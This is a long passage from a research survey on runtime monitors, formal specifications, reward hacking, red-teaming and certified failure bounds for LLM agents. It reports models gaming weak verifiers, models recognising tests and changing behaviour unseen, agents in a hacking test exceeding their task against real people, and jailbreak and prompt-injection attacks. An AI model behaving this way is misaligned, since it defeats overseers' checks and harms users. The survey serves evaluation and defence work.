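With a weaker version of the model, putting the rules in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from structured rules that come with the benchmark. The results therefore show how well enforcement works when the rules are already precise, but company manuals rarely state rules that precisely.

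Blocking alone can leave an agent stuck, because some agents keep proposing the same forbidden call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor that also suggests a permitted next step. For example, if a travel manual requires a distance check before any booking and the agent tries to book a train without one, the monitor blocks the booking and proposes the check.

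MENTOR finds such steps by treating the session as a game in which the agent chooses the tool calls and the environment determines the results. It works out in advance which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would bring the agent closer to finishing. This resembles the test for a viable prefix, except that the agent does not control what the tools return.

An agent using the open model Gemma 4 attempted each of 47 tasks five times. It succeeded in all five attempts on 51% of tasks without a monitor, 62% with a monitor that only blocks actions, and 72% with MENTOR. With so few tasks, the gap between the two monitors could be due to chance. MENTOR also uses a language model to turn requests and some tool results into facts, and errors in those facts can lead to wrong verdicts.

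### False alarms

People will soon switch off a monitor that stops many harmless actions. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a monitor would stop harmless actions by applying temporal-logic rules to recorded AgentDojo runs. Each of their five general rules requires earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device.

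| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Much of this is due to the recordings, which contain only one user message per run, at the start, so the user never has an opportunity to approve anything. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore forbids every transfer, and many of the banking tasks consist of making payments. A list of suspicious tool names would have given the same verdicts. The recordings also lack timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could not use them to test rules such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old".

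Some agent data does include approvals. In 1,980 recorded customer-service conversations from another benchmark, Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of cases the user had given permission before the agent changed anything. A shop that asks for confirmation before each refund would have the facts needed to apply these rules.

The percentages in the table come from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a current model may be vulnerable to different attacks and make different tool calls. With only 123 harmless runs, the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from 22% to 38%. A replay also cannot show what a live agent would do after a block. The agent might stop, or it might find a permitted way to finish the task, as agents often did with FORGE in customer service.

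More specific rules raise fewer false alarms. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule on moving money with one that flags a transfer only if the payee does not appear in earlier account data. The share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, but the share of successful attacks flagged also fell, from 79% to 70%. If outsiders can influence the account data, they can make the rule give the wrong result, so the monitor has to track where each record came from.

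When Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo across 22 models, ContrAgent cut the rate of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false alarm rate of only 0.8%. But it took its list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a real company has no such list for tasks nobody has done yet.

When attacks are rare, even a moderate false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 requests a day, and ten of them contain an attack that would succeed. At the overall rates in the table, the five general rules would flag seven of the attacks and about 2,900 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 420 would be real. If the false-alarm rate were 0.8%, a small team could review the roughly 80 false alarms a day. Kekatos and colleagues consider their general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not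 for blocking actions.

The refund history rule avoids this problem because it tests directly for what the shop wants to prevent. If the ledger is correct, every refund the rule blocks would have taken total refunds above the payment. The five general rules instead use the type of action as a sign of possible harm, although most transfers, emails and deletions are harmless.

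## Whether the specification says what was meant

A specification error is a mismatch between a specification and what its author meant. FORGE enforces a mistaken policy as strictly as a correct one, and Lean accepts a valid proof that a program meets a useless specification, so somebody has to look for such errors separately.

### Ways to get a sorting rule wrong

An example test from Imperial College London takes a function meant to sort a list of numbers, runs it on many random lists, and checks that no number in the result is larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The test must also check that the result contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

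For the list [3, 1, 3], different versions of the rule have these effects:

| Requirement on the result | Results allowed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | [], [1, 3], [7, 8] and endless others | Too weak |
| Smallest first, with no number missing or new | [1, 3], [1, 3, 3], [1, 1, 3] and endless others | Too weak |
| Smallest first, each number as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] | Correct |
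| Each number larger than the last, and as often as in the input | None | Impossible to satisfy |
| Largest first, each number as often as in the input | [3, 3, 1] | Another fair reading of "sort the list" |

A rule can also be too strong without being impossible to satisfy. If a function sorts orders by price, requiring orders with equal prices to stay in their original sequence will block functions that would have suited most users. Preconditions can be too strong as well. If the specification covers only lists without repeated numbers, a function can meet it and still return anything for [3, 1, 3].

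A single specification can exclude inputs the program should handle and also allow wrong outputs. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification that a language model wrote for a Java method. The method switches letters between upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the method should handle. The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so it would allow "a" to become "Q". A verifier accepted the specification because the method satisfies it.

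### An audit of expert-written specifications

People make these mistakes too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. A model writes its own specification from the description and proves it equivalent to the reference, meaning that exactly the same functions satisfy both. The model also writes a function and proves that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one problem.

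In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave every CLEVER problem to three agents, one running on Kimi K2.5, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that could not prove two specifications equivalent could report that one was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the description, but it had to support this with an argument or a counterexample. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

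In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the author had expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, someone might mean "if the list has any elements, the result is the largest" but write "the list has elements and the result is the largest", which no function can satisfy for an empty list. In 21 references, the author had misread the description.

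Another 13 problems had a sound reference that no agent's specification matched, because the description allowed more than one reading. The readings usually differed on inputs at the edge of what the function should accept. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write up to four readings of each problem it had not yet matched. This raised its matches from 61 to only 65 of the 80 problems with sound references.

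The best agent completed 59 of the 161 problems under CLEVER's own rules. The agents did much better when they proved code against their own specifications. Four problems were impossible as set, two of them because they depended on unsolved conjectures. Claude wrote a valid specification and a proved program for 151 of the other 157 (96.2%), compared with 90.4% for GPT-5.4 and 75.2% for Kimi. These figures are less certain than the count of faulty references, because the agents themselves judged whether their specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgments, but the CLEVER team did not review them.

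Writing a proof does not reliably reveal a bad specification. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty reference specifications, and such proofs were more common when the fault made the specification weaker. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed far more faults.

Even that comparison can treat unrelated specifications as equivalent. CLEVER's theorem states that any function meets the first specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the second on all inputs. If no function can meet either specification, the theorem is automatically true, so the impossible sorting rule is "equivalent" to a rule that the result must be longer than itself. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input, or requiring a working function that meets each one.

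### Testing a specification

A specification is too strong if it rejects a correct output and too weak if it accepts a wrong one. For the input [3, 1, 3], a sorting specification should accept [1, 3, 3] and reject both [] and [1, 3]. Testers can generate wrong outputs by introducing a small fault into a working program, such as changing a plus to a minus, and collecting the outputs that change. The altered program is called a mutant.

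Preconditions need their own tests. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one. But its precondition rejected every input the function had to handle, so the specification did not constrain the output for any of them.

A proof can show that no function meets a specification. The strictly increasing rule, for example, cannot be met because the result must contain two 3s, and neither can be larger than the other. One function, with a proof that it meets the specification, is enough to show that a specification can be met.

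Test results are more useful when they show which part to fix. One existing technique creates 33 mutants of the letter-case method and measures the share that fail verification. The faulty specification scores 0.36, an empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. Removing the bad precondition raises the score only to 0.39, and the new score doesn't show where the remaining fault is. Misu and colleagues instead score the precondition and the postcondition separately, on whether each accepts what is right and rejects what is wrong. With these scores as feedback, Codex, Claude Code and a third agent wrote good specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests they had not seen.

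The same methods apply to a policy translated from ordinary language. Suppose the shop's manual allows refunds for damage reported "within 14 days". The translator has to decide whether the 14 days start at the order or the delivery. Staff's past refund decisions can serve as correct examples, and moving the damage report for an approved refund from day 14 to day 15 gives an incorrect one. But if every parcel in the examples arrived on the day it was ordered, the tests cannot distinguish the two readings. Success at completing tasks is weaker evidence of a faithful translation. The airline agents that Palumbo and colleagues tested completed more tasks with a policy translated into Datalog, but this does not show that every rule kept its meaning.

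### How well models write specifications

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, the newest from late 2025, on 164 short programming problems. A specification passed if a model could prove that it held for every correct example (about 756 per problem) and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, writing specifications that passed for 28.05% of the problems, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 1.22%.

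These low scores partly reflect how hard the proofs were. Even with specifications written by experts, the best model proved all the correct examples for only 50 of the 164 problems, or 30.5%. Gemini's own specifications passed on 46, close to that ceiling. On problems from the same source, Sosso and colleagues' newer agents produced specifications they judged valid for 87.0 to 98.8% of the problems over several runs. This is probably closer to what current models can do for short functions, although the agents were judging their own specifications.

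Passing a verifier is a poor sign of a specification's quality. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications from six language models and two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had altered the code it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% both held in most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. The models ranged from CodeLlama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the average is a weak guide to the strongest ones.

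Rules about the middle of a computation are harder to write than rules about its result. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) had models insert checks into working programs. The checks from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, scored 0.63 for holding in correct runs but only 0.26 for catching faulty ones. In a program that merges overlapping time intervals, checking that the list has at least zero elements would be useless. Checking that no intervals overlap before the merge would be too strong, since the merge is what removes overlaps. Training on checks that had passed tests on both correct and faulty programs improved the score for catching faulty runs, in the best case more than fourfold.

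Agents can also write useful specifications for large systems if checks against the real system stop them from distorting the specification. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote invariants for 48 open-source systems, along with a simplified model of how each system behaves. The model has to allow everything that the real system does in recorded runs, which prevents the agent from making it too strict. Specula then searches the model's states for violations of the invariants. If the model is too loose, the search finds violations that the real code cannot reproduce. Specula found 249 bugs and reproduced all of them in the real code. Developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 reported to them.

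Copying a rule from a textbook can be a mistake, as one of the systems, MongoDB, shows. In the standard protocol for keeping copies of a database in agreement, an entry counts as committed only once most servers have stored it permanently. MongoDB can be set to report an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, which is faster but less durable. Checking MongoDB against the textbook rule would report this deliberate choice as a bug. Specula found the change in the project's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant.

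### Training against an imperfect checker

A model that rarely hits a loophole by chance can come to hit it often if it is trained against the checker. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If a wrong output scores as well as a right one, the score does not push the model toward the right one.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this with a simple task. The model replaces each of six digits with a two-digit code made of 1s and 2s, giving a 12-digit answer, but the checker tests only the last two digits. Of the 4,096 possible answers to each task, 1,024 earn the full reward, but only one is correct.

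Outside such artificial tasks, researchers usually have no perfect checker to compare with, so they cannot measure the damage exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) reports an experiment that had one. A 4-billion-parameter model trained against several weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every output. Training against one weakened checker produced a lower true score than training on the exact score in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most. Another checker that accepted too much did more harm.

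*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar failure in reasoning tasks where models had to find a general rule behind labelled examples. Some answers satisfied the checker without stating one. Formal proof does not remove the problem if the specification is weak. In one of Tan's Dafny tasks, the specification included a helper function that computed the required answer. The model returned the helper's result and earned the full reward without writing the algorithm.

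Even without training, generating many outputs and keeping one that passes can let a wrong output past a weak checker, as with the shop's retried refunds. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar confirmed Stroebl and colleagues' finding that wrong programs from weaker models pass the tests more often than those from stronger models.

Developers can look for loopholes before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker itself to find wrong outputs that it accepts. A code checker might, for example, run only the tests that the model can see. When models are trained to write specifications, a trivial specification that passes the verifier can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* (2026) addresses this known loophole by giving zero reward to empty rules such as "ensures true" and to any output that alters the program.

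A more accurate checker helps, at least when the checker is a language model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two such judges with the majority vote of a reference panel. When the judge agreed with the panel 76 to 82% of the time, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. The two scores rose together when the judge agreed 92% of the time, though the panel still rejected 15 to 28% of the points that this judge newly awarded during training.

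### Guaranteed safe AI

The rules so far concern text, code and records, but some researchers want similar guarantees about effects on the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a safety specification that defines acceptable effects with a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

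Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers look for inputs that testers missed, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

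The world model extends the approach beyond format and code. A rule against making dangerous viruses concerns what DNA does after a machine has produced it, so the verifier needs a description of those effects. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works internally. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, describes a "gatekeeper" that receives a plan and a proof of its safety from the AI, and lets the plan take effect only if the proof is valid.

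Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by noting that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, that bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, which is a good reason to approve plans for short periods. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can examine them. This is their best argument, because testers also assume that test conditions resemble real use.

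They concede that "harm" is hard to define. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about their life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may correlate closely with harm under normal conditions but stop doing so once an AI system optimises for it, as happened with the weakened checkers above.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered neither the landing nor a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. He argues that to predict what a new virus does to people, scientists would have to simulate a whole human body for years, but an advanced simulation in 2022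 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a proof about a DNA synthesiser, the buyer would still need to establish that their machine matches the one in the proof. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case from biology, estimating that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be vague as long as it is not wrong. Guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people does not require predicting how ill it would make them. Scientists could compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and block the virus if any pair might let it in. This rule would be sound but incomplete, because it would also block some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that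 the full plan is beyond current capabilities. The rule covers only infection, so it would not stop someone from ordering the gene for a poison.

Omohundro suggests a simpler rule, in which a biosafety board lists the allowed DNA sequences and the machine rejects all others. A program can check this with a lookup, without a simulation. This is more practical than Ammann's proposal because the formal rule leaves out harm, but the board still has to judge which sequences are safe, and someone still has to protect the machine from tampering.

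Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite the dangers of general AI to argue that guarantees are needed, but turn to narrow, well-understood settings to argue that they are possible. Ammann partly agrees. She thinks the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains well but chatbots poorly, because language is too open to specify safety formally. On this view, a guarantee could cover a refund assistant's payments but not its conversation.

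Later work has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas, which Dalrymple initially led. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving so quickly. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect systems such as power grids. He also expected proofs to be harder for models to game than tests, since a proof must cover every case of the program's behaviour. But Tan's results show that a model can still exploit a weak specification.

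Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The plan makes cybersecurity the initial focus. Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications as AI takes over the proofs. Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models of the world or specifications. The programme is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification, and research on how the people affected can agree on which risks are acceptable.

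## Testing, red-teaming and computed bounds on failure

A correct specification doesn't show how often a model would break it. To find out, engineers run the model on test requests and count the failures, or search for requests that make it fail. If they can read the model's token probabilities, they can also bound the failure probability with certainty rather than statistical confidence.

### What a clean test result shows

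Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 3,000 randomly chosen customer requests and finds no wrong refunds. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% at q = 0.1% and smaller at any higher rate. The shop can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

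When some tests fail, statisticians often use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives lower and upper limits on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to harmful outputs. Its version splits the 5% chance of error between the two limits, so 3,000 clean samples give an upper limit of 0.12% instead of 0.1%.

At 10,000 requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% still means ten wrong refunds. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and a person or a program has to judge each one.

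The limit also holds only for requests like those sampled. A test on November's requests doesn't cover January, when customers return Christmas presents. The samples must also be independent. If the shop ran 30 requests 100 times each and got 3,000 clean outputs, it would learn a lot about those 30 requests and little about the rest. Even if 9.5% of all requests failed every time, a random choice of 30 would include none of them one time in twenty.

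*Compared to What?* (2026) cites several studies in which models reacted to changes that left a prompt's meaning intact, and therefore uses paraphrases as a baseline in tests for bias. If an assistant's answer changes when the customer's name changes from a man's to a woman's, the tester needs to know how often a paraphrase alone would have changed it.

A statistical guarantee can cover altered inputs, but computing it takes a lot of GPU time. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers attackers who change some tokens in a harmful request or add a suffix to it. For each request, the researchers drew a million random samples and counted how many a detector still recognised as harmful. The full set of tests, with 50 requests per configuration, took about two weeks on eight data-centre GPUs. Each guarantee covers one request with 99% confidence. If the errors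 were independent, the chance that all 50 guarantees hold could be as low as 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

### What red-teaming can find

A red team picks the requests it thinks are most likely to make the model fail. One success proves that a failure exists, but a lack of success proves much less, because the attempts are not a random sample and the 3/n limit does not apply to them. The model may be robust, or the team may have missed an attack that someone else will find.

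The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks new models in this way. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system AISI tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But between model generations, its testers went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules), roughly a 40-fold increase. This time measures the attacker's effort, which is useful for comparing models but is not a failure rate. Once someone shares a jailbreak, others can use it without spending those hours.

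Red-teaming can also reveal harms that nobody wrote a rule for. A tester might pose as a customer's former partner, ask a shop's chatbot about a refund, and get the customer's new address in the reply. The refund itself could satisfy every rule the shop has. The shop can then add a rule about addresses.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an AISI test of hacking skills in which agents unexpectedly went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they run. A program can enforce limits on internet access, but AISI tightened those limits only after seeing what the agents did.

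### Models that suspect a test

A test result predicts real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, but models often recognise that they are being tested. This is hard to correct for because it can make their behaviour better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, so a confusing test may make a model look less safe than it is.

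In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment. It may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line told the model both that it was in a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

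Testers cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal whether it suspects a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. The safety lab Apollo Research saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent by reading its actions and reasoning. AISI also warns that awareness of testing and the limited number of scenarios restrict what its sabotage tests can show.

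If a model behaves differently on tests than on real requests, passing 3,000 tests bounds its failure rate only on requests that look like tests, and running more tests does not fix this.

### BEAVER's tree search

Sampling draws outputs at random and has to infer the probabilities from them. A language model computes those probabilities anyway, and BEAVER, the tool built by Suresh and colleagues, uses them directly. For one prompt, it computes a lower and an upper limit on P, the probability that the output complies with a specification. Exact values of P are usually out of reach, but the limits are certain at every stage:

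1. BEAVER starts with the empty output, which has probability 1 and is unresolved.
2. It takes the most probable unresolved text and runs the model on it once. This gives the probability of every possible next token, and so of every text that is one token longer.
3. It runs the checker on finished outputs and sorts them into compliant and violating. If a violation cannot be undone by later tokens, it can also reject an unfinished text, along with everything that might follow.
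4. The lower limit is the total probability of the compliant outputs. The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the violating ones. BEAVER then returns to step 2.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1, and the rule forbids C. After A, the probability is 0.6 that the output ends, 0.2 that an allowed token follows and 0.2 that a forbidden one follows.

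| | Compliant | Violating | Unresolved | Limits on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| After expanding the start | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 to 0.90 |
| After expanding A | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.76 |

The 0.42 in the last row is 0.7 × 0.6, the probability of writing A and stopping. The forbidden continuation of A has probability 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and adding the 0.10 for C gives 0.24. The allowed continuation of A, with probability 0.14, and B, with 0.20, remain unresolved. P would be 0.42 if all the unresolved text violated the rule and 0.76 if it all complied. So after two runs of the model, the failure probability must lie between 0.24 and 0.58.

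BEAVER would expand B next because 0.20 is more than 0.14. If every output that starts with B were allowed, resolving them would raise the lower limit to 0.62 and leave the upper limit at 0.76.

Suresh and colleagues prove that no method can resolve every text with a probability above a chosen threshold in fewer runs of the model than a search in this order. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so the search can reach everything above the threshold without expanding anything below it. Fewer than 100 texts of the same length can each have a probability above 1%, which keeps the work manageable. However, the limits can stay far apart even after every text above the threshold has been resolved. For example, a thousand unresolved texts with a probability of 0.05% each would leave a gap of 0.5.

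### Tests on 12 models

Suresh and colleagues tested whether 12 open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters would reveal email addresses from the Enron archive, write insecure code, express stereotypes or produce toxic text. BEAVER ran the model up to 100 times per prompt, stopping earlier if the limits came within 0.01 of each other. The table shows, for six of the models, the percentage of prompts on which BEAVER proved that the model fails more than 10% of the time.

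| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Stereotypes | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65 | 40 | 49 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64 | 57 | 12 | 50 |
| Phi-4 14B | 57 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 66 | 10 | 82 | 2 |

A single safety score would hide these differences. For example, Mistral Nemo has the highest figure of the 12 models for stereotypes but one of the lower figures for toxicity.

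A zero in the table means that BEAVER proved no prompt risky, which does not always mean that the model is safe. On stereotypes and toxicity, BEAVER used 99 of its 100 runs on average for Phi-4, so its limits had hardly ever closed when it stopped, and it had not shown that the prompts were safe. The zeros for Qwen3 4B are better evidence of safety, because BEAVER needed only 48 and 71 runs on average. Where the limits closed, they showed that the model fails at most about 11% of the time. BEAVER also nearly always ran out of runs on Llama 3.2 3B, which looks safest overall, and Suresh and colleagues suspect that tighter limits would reveal more risks.

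In tests on six models, BEAVER proved more prompts risky than a sampling method on three of the four properties, even though the sampler was allowed ten times as many runs: 25.0% against 8.8% for insecure code, 6.6% against 2.0% for stereotypes, and 10.3% against 4.0% for toxicity. The methods tied at about 55% on privacy, where outputs had at most 16 tokens. In other tests with equal budgets, on five models with up to 70 billion parameters, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky.

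The sampler was at a disadvantage because it too had to produce bounds that hold with certainty, and it wasted much of its budget redrawing the same likely outputs. A tester who accepts 95% confidence can use every draw, including the repeats. A thousand runs of the model produce about 31 outputs of 32 tokens each, and if seven of those fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is above 10%. For risks that large, ordinary testing performs better than the comparison suggests.

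### Where the bounds stop

Long outputs are difficult because the probability is spread over so many possible outputs that a hundred runs may confirm very little of it as safe. Proving a prompt risky can take far fewer runs, since one forbidden word near the beginning makes every output that continues from it a violation. The outputs in the main tests had at most 48 tokens. For models that write long reasoning before they answer, Suresh and colleagues sample the reasoning and compute bounds only for the answer.

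BEAVER's limits hold for one exact prompt. If a model behaves well because that prompt looks like a test, BEAVER measures the behaviour correctly, but the result may not carry over to a customer's request.

BEAVER also needs the probabilities of all tokens, which customers of hosted models usually cannot get. Developers can run it on their own models before release, and anyone can run it on an open-weight model. Suresh and colleagues see the greatest need for it with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the filters and masks around it, leaving only the model's own behavior.

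The certainty applies only to the rule that the checker tests. A program cannot decide whether a text is toxic in every sense people care about, so BEAVER uses a toxicity detector, and the bounds it computes describe how often that detector would flag an output. The privacy rule checks only for email addresses, so an output that reveals a phone number would pass.

Such a rule can also flag harmless text. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' tests, a user asks for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and any answer that names one of three packages counts as harmful. One answer counted as harmful because it listed Scapy, described as useful for "network-related tasks", after a warning that hacking is illegal.

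### Proving that rare failures exist

BEAVER searches the most probable outputs first, which suits failure rates of 10% better than rates of one in a million. Nazeri and colleagues look for rare failures with a tree search guided towards harmful text. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to a prompt, average the model's internal activations over each group, and use the difference between the averages as a direction associated with harm. The search expands partial outputs that have both a high probability and activations pointing in that direction, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful outputs it finds.

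The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm because it includes only outputs that the model can produce, at their true probabilities. If the direction is poor, the search finds less harm, so the bound is lower but still valid.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for bomb ingredients, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.8 found no harmful answer in about a thousand generated tokens, so the Clopper–Pearson method put the probability of a harmful answer between 0 and 4.9%. The tree search proved that this probability was at least six in ten million.

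Together these results show that the failure is possible, but they leave its probability uncertain by a factor of about 80,000, partly because so few answers were sampled. In a test on Phi-4, the upper limit of 26% corresponds to only about a dozen answers. More sampling would lower the upper limit quickly, but raising the lower limit would require either very many samples or a search like this.

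The search also returns the harmful answers it finds, much as a red team would. In one experiment it found a token, "IAA", that the model rarely chose but that led to harmful answers. Developers can use such answers for further training.

Suresh and colleagues object that a lower bound on the probability of harm can prove danger but not safety, because the true probability may be far above the bound. They also found that Nazeri and colleagues' method proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did with an equal budget.

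### Turning the model into a Markov chain

Probabilistic model checking is another way to compute such limits. Engineers have long used it on systems they can describe as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. It can test rules such as "with probability at least 0.9, the output names a currency within 20 tokens".

A language model can produce far too many texts to include them all in a Markov chain, so *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) builds the chain from a restricted set of tokens. A result for the restricted chain applies to the full model only if the discarded tokens are accounted for. Dropping just 1% of the probability at each of 32 steps removes about 28% in total.

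*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) gives every path kept in its chain the same probability as in the model and assigns the remaining probability to special end states. The total probability of the successful paths is then a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success, and adding the probability in the end states gives an upper bound. BEAVER likewise treats as unresolved the probability of tokens it ignores to save time.

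The method also covers many inputs by reporting the share whose success probability is certain to exceed a chosen level. Because each input's figure is a lower bound, the true share among the tested inputs is at least as high as the reported one. A lower bound is therefore safe for rules about success, but for a rule about failure it would make failures look rarer than they are.

### From one prompt to many

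Researchers combine proven bounds with random sampling to draw conclusions about untested prompts. Suresh and colleagues took one request for a private email address and put 50 randomly drawn texts in front of it, each designed to get round the model's safeguards. For Llama 3.2 3B, BEAVER proved that 29 of the 50 resulting prompts were risky. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives 95% confidence that BEAVER would find between 43% and 72% of all such prompts risky. For Qwen3 4B, with 21 risky prompts, the range is 28% to 57%. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty from sampling, because BEAVER's verdict on each prompt is certain.

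*Lumos* (2025) specifies several certificates of this kind, including one for bias that uses 1,000 random prompts and one for questions about precision medicine that uses 200. A privacy certificate again places random text before a request for an email address from the Enron archive. That text can include a sentence telling the model that it is helping to restore corrupted records. BEAVER computes both limits for each of 50 prompts. Because these limits are probabilities rather than yes-or-no verdicts, the certificate uses a Bernstein bound, which limits the average of a set of numbers.

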